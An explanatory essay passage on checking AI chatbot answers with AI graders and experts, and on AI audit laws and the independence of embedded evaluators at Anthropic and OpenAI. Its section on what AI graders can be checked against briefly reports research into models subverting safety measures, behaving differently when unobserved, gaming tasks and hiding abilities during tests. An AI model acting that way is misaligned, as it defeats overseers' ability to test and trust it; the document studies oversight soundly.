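Each model makes 1,000 mistakes in every row. When k is 0, both models are wrong on 100 questions, the number expected by chance. When k is 0.5, both are wrong on 550, and the grader flags none of these answers because it would have given the same ones.

The random sample leaves even more wrong answers unread, but no kind of mistake is more likely to be left out than another. The pharmacist finds errors in about 9% of the 500 answers she reads, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. If the testers know that she overlooks a tenth of the errors, they can correct the estimate to 10%, the true rate. The errors she finds also show what the remaining errors are like.

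If the expert sees only flagged answers, she can't tell from them what she is missing. She will never find a mistake that both models make, however carefully she works and however many answers the chatbot gives. For example, if both models wrongly treat a certain antibiotic as safe to take with a blood thinner, no answer with that mistake will be flagged for her.

The policy's results also look better as it misses more errors. As k rises from 0 to 0.9, the pharmacist's work falls from 90 hours to nine, the error rate she would report falls from 8.1% to 0.8%, and the share of answers on which the grader and the chatbot agree rises from 82% to 98%. A manager might take all three changes as signs that the chatbot has improved, although it still gives 1,000 wrong answers.

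Testers can fix the policy by adding a random sample of answers the grader did not flag. If k is 0.5 and the pharmacist also reads 500 of the 9,100 unflagged answers, she finds about 27 more errors. At that rate, all the unflagged answers would contain about 495 errors. Adding the 405 among the flagged answers again gives an estimated error rate of 9%. This takes her 70 hours, instead of the 500 needed to read every answer. A purely random sample of 1,400 answers would take the same time and give a slightly more precise error rate (a margin of 1.5 points instead of 1.8), so it is better if testers only need a score. But she would find only 126 errors instead of 432, so the combination is better for learning how to repair the chatbot.

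Even the combination can miss a rare danger. If 20 of the unflagged answers get the same deadly interaction wrong, a random sample of 500 will miss all of them about a third of the time. A pharmacist who knows which interactions kill people can ask for all the answers about those, which is a better use of her knowledge than reading more answers at random.

It makes sense to check every entry in an answer key, because each one affects the score of every system that takes the test. Checking every output of a single system rarely makes sense, because the testers need to know the error rate and the kinds of error but don't have to correct each answer.

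### What can an AI grader be checked against?

The pharmacist can't work out k from the two models' answers alone. The models agree on 91% of the answers when k is 0.5, but they would also agree on 91% if their mistakes were unrelated and each model were right about 95% of the time. To tell these cases apart, someone needs to know the right answers from another source.

That other source doesn't have to be an expert's opinion. Testers could check answers about drug interactions against a maintained database, and they can run a program to see whether it works. As tools and records improve, experts may need to judge fewer answers. But someone still has to notice when the database is out of date, or when a program passes its tests but does the wrong thing. In other cases, such as a reply to a suicidal person, testers may never learn the outcome. Expert judgement is the best standard they have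 for such replies, even though psychiatrists disagree about them.

An AI grader might also have a stake in the result. In its work at OpenAI, Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert safety measures that apply to themselves or their successors. If some do, a model would be an unreliable grader of its successor. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models are becoming too aware of their situation for developers to test how they behave when they believe nobody is watching.

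Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less worried about today's models. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that when they game a task, they don't do it for a long-term goal beyond that task. Such goals are probably not yet a reason to distrust AI graders in ordinary tests. The precautions add little work, however, because testers already have other reasons to use another developer's grader and to hide known bad transcripts among the ones it reads. If the grader misses those, testers can't rely on it, whatever its motive.

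### Choices that accuracy doesn't settle

A perfect grader would still leave some decisions open. Suppose two chatbots advise patients on how urgently they need care. One misses 50 emergencies and sends 100 people to hospital needlessly. The other misses 20 emergencies and sends 400 people needlessly. The first makes fewer mistakes (150 against 420), but the second is better if one missed emergency is worse than ten needless trips. A hospital can't settle that question by counting the mistakes more accurately.

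The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed about a choice of this kind. The need to choose is a good reason not to leave the weights to an AI grader, which would apply weights that nobody had chosen. It is a weaker reason to rely on experts, because although a doctor knows better than most people what a missed emergency does to a patient, patients and taxpayers have as much right as she does to say how many needless trips are acceptable. An AI system could help them decide by showing which chatbot would score best under each set of weights.

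The argument from responsibility has similar limits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the company remains responsible for the safety of its models even when outsiders evaluate them. Courts may hold companies to that. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state sued the company because a company, unlike an AI grader, can pay damages and change its conduct.

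An executive who releases a model after reading an AI-written summary is just as responsible as one who consulted 20 biologists. She needs to be able to justify afterwards why she believed the summary, and new auditing laws are one attempt to define what justification would be sufficient.

### What the laws require

In 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large developers of the most advanced models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the requirement first applies to it, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and assesses its internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in AI safety.

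According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The auditor must also get access to all necessary materials, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that (DLA Piper, 2026).

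Crowell & Moring describes the audits more broadly than Skadden does, as examining the models' risks and the measures against them. The difference affects whether auditors need scientific expertise. An accountant could confirm that a company ran all the biological tests it had promised, but it takes a biologist to judge whether the tests were too easy. If auditors check only compliance, a company with a weak test and complete records would pass.

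California took another route. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which covers how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, describes minimum standards for any AI audit that a state law calls for. According to a later CalMatters digest, written before the signing, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or carry out an audit if they have a relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not punish employees for whistleblowing, and they can lose their place in the registry for a violation.

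The registry controls who may audit, but California doesn't require frontier developers to have an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" at a hearing because the field has no objective standards for the quality of an auditor. She feared that a registry without such standards would encourage inconsistent audits. The bill's author accepted an amendment that makes auditors document their claims about how well their methods work. This helps only people who can judge the evidence in those documents.

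Europe's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, according to NPR. NPR also wrote in the autumn that no law anywhere mandates such evaluations. That is still true in practice, because the duty in Illinois begins in 2028 and may not include testing the models.

These laws require independence, and in Illinois also competence, but none of the conditions described here depends on how many outputs a person reads. An auditor could meet them and have AI do most of the reading, as METR did in the Hugging Face case. Competence requires human judgement, because someone has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the reviewers asked the company more than two dozen questions about specific passages. They also read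 a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version. An AI system could have suggested many of the questions, but the reviewers had to decide which replies to accept, and METR put its name to the review.

Using AI also raises a new question about auditors' independence. An auditor who uses Claude to read Anthropic's records relies on a model made by the company being audited, as METR did when it used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI. A rule about financial interests would hardly cover this dependence.

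### Are the evaluators independent?

Until the Illinois audits begin, outsiders examine the leading companies on terms they negotiate with those companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who work inside a company like this are called embedded. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. A month later OpenAI admitted four organisations, on narrower terms. The table compares three of the arrangements.

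| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who are not on an approved list | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for more access |
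| Limits on publication | No veto, but Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay secret |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research accepted another unusual restriction, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a test was stopped early, OpenAI declines to confirm it, and Apollo can't establish it independently, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

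Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

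Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to meeting these requirements. If METR thinks a deletion by Anthropic was unjustified, it can say so publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal what was deleted. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval before it publishes.

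Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators place inside the largest banks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank doesn't choose its examiners. An evaluator that wants to be invited again has a reason to soften its criticism.

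Negotiations over publication show how much depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators editorial freedom in September. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites unnamed people who said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

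Funding can also create a conflict of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate business relationship, so an Accenture evaluator who finds a serious fault in Claude would make it harder for her colleagues to sell.

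METR and Transluce avoid the most direct conflict of interest by taking no payment for this kind of work, but they still depend on the companies for access and computing power. METR discloses that its use of unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. Goodfire, the fourth organisation at OpenAI, studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

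Completely separating evaluators from AI developers would mean losing expertise. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people who know enough to evaluate these systems will probably have met the people who build them. A retired judge with no ties to the industry would be independent but could not tell whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test.

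An evaluator can still contradict the company that gave it access. Anthropic said its July models had not crossed a threshold, but METR found it plausible that they had. This disagreement is better evidence of independence than any contract clause, though it comes from one organisation with a reputation to protect and no fee at stake. A firm that depends on such contracts for its income might have worded its finding more mildly.

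The Illinois law will not solve this problem. It forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, but the developer still hires the auditor, as companies hire the accountants who examine their books. DLA Piper describes a federal draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee auditing organisations, but developers would still hire them. To make evaluators as independent as bank examiners, lawmakers would have to let a public body assign them and pay them from a common fund, so that they could not lose their next assignment over an unwelcome finding.
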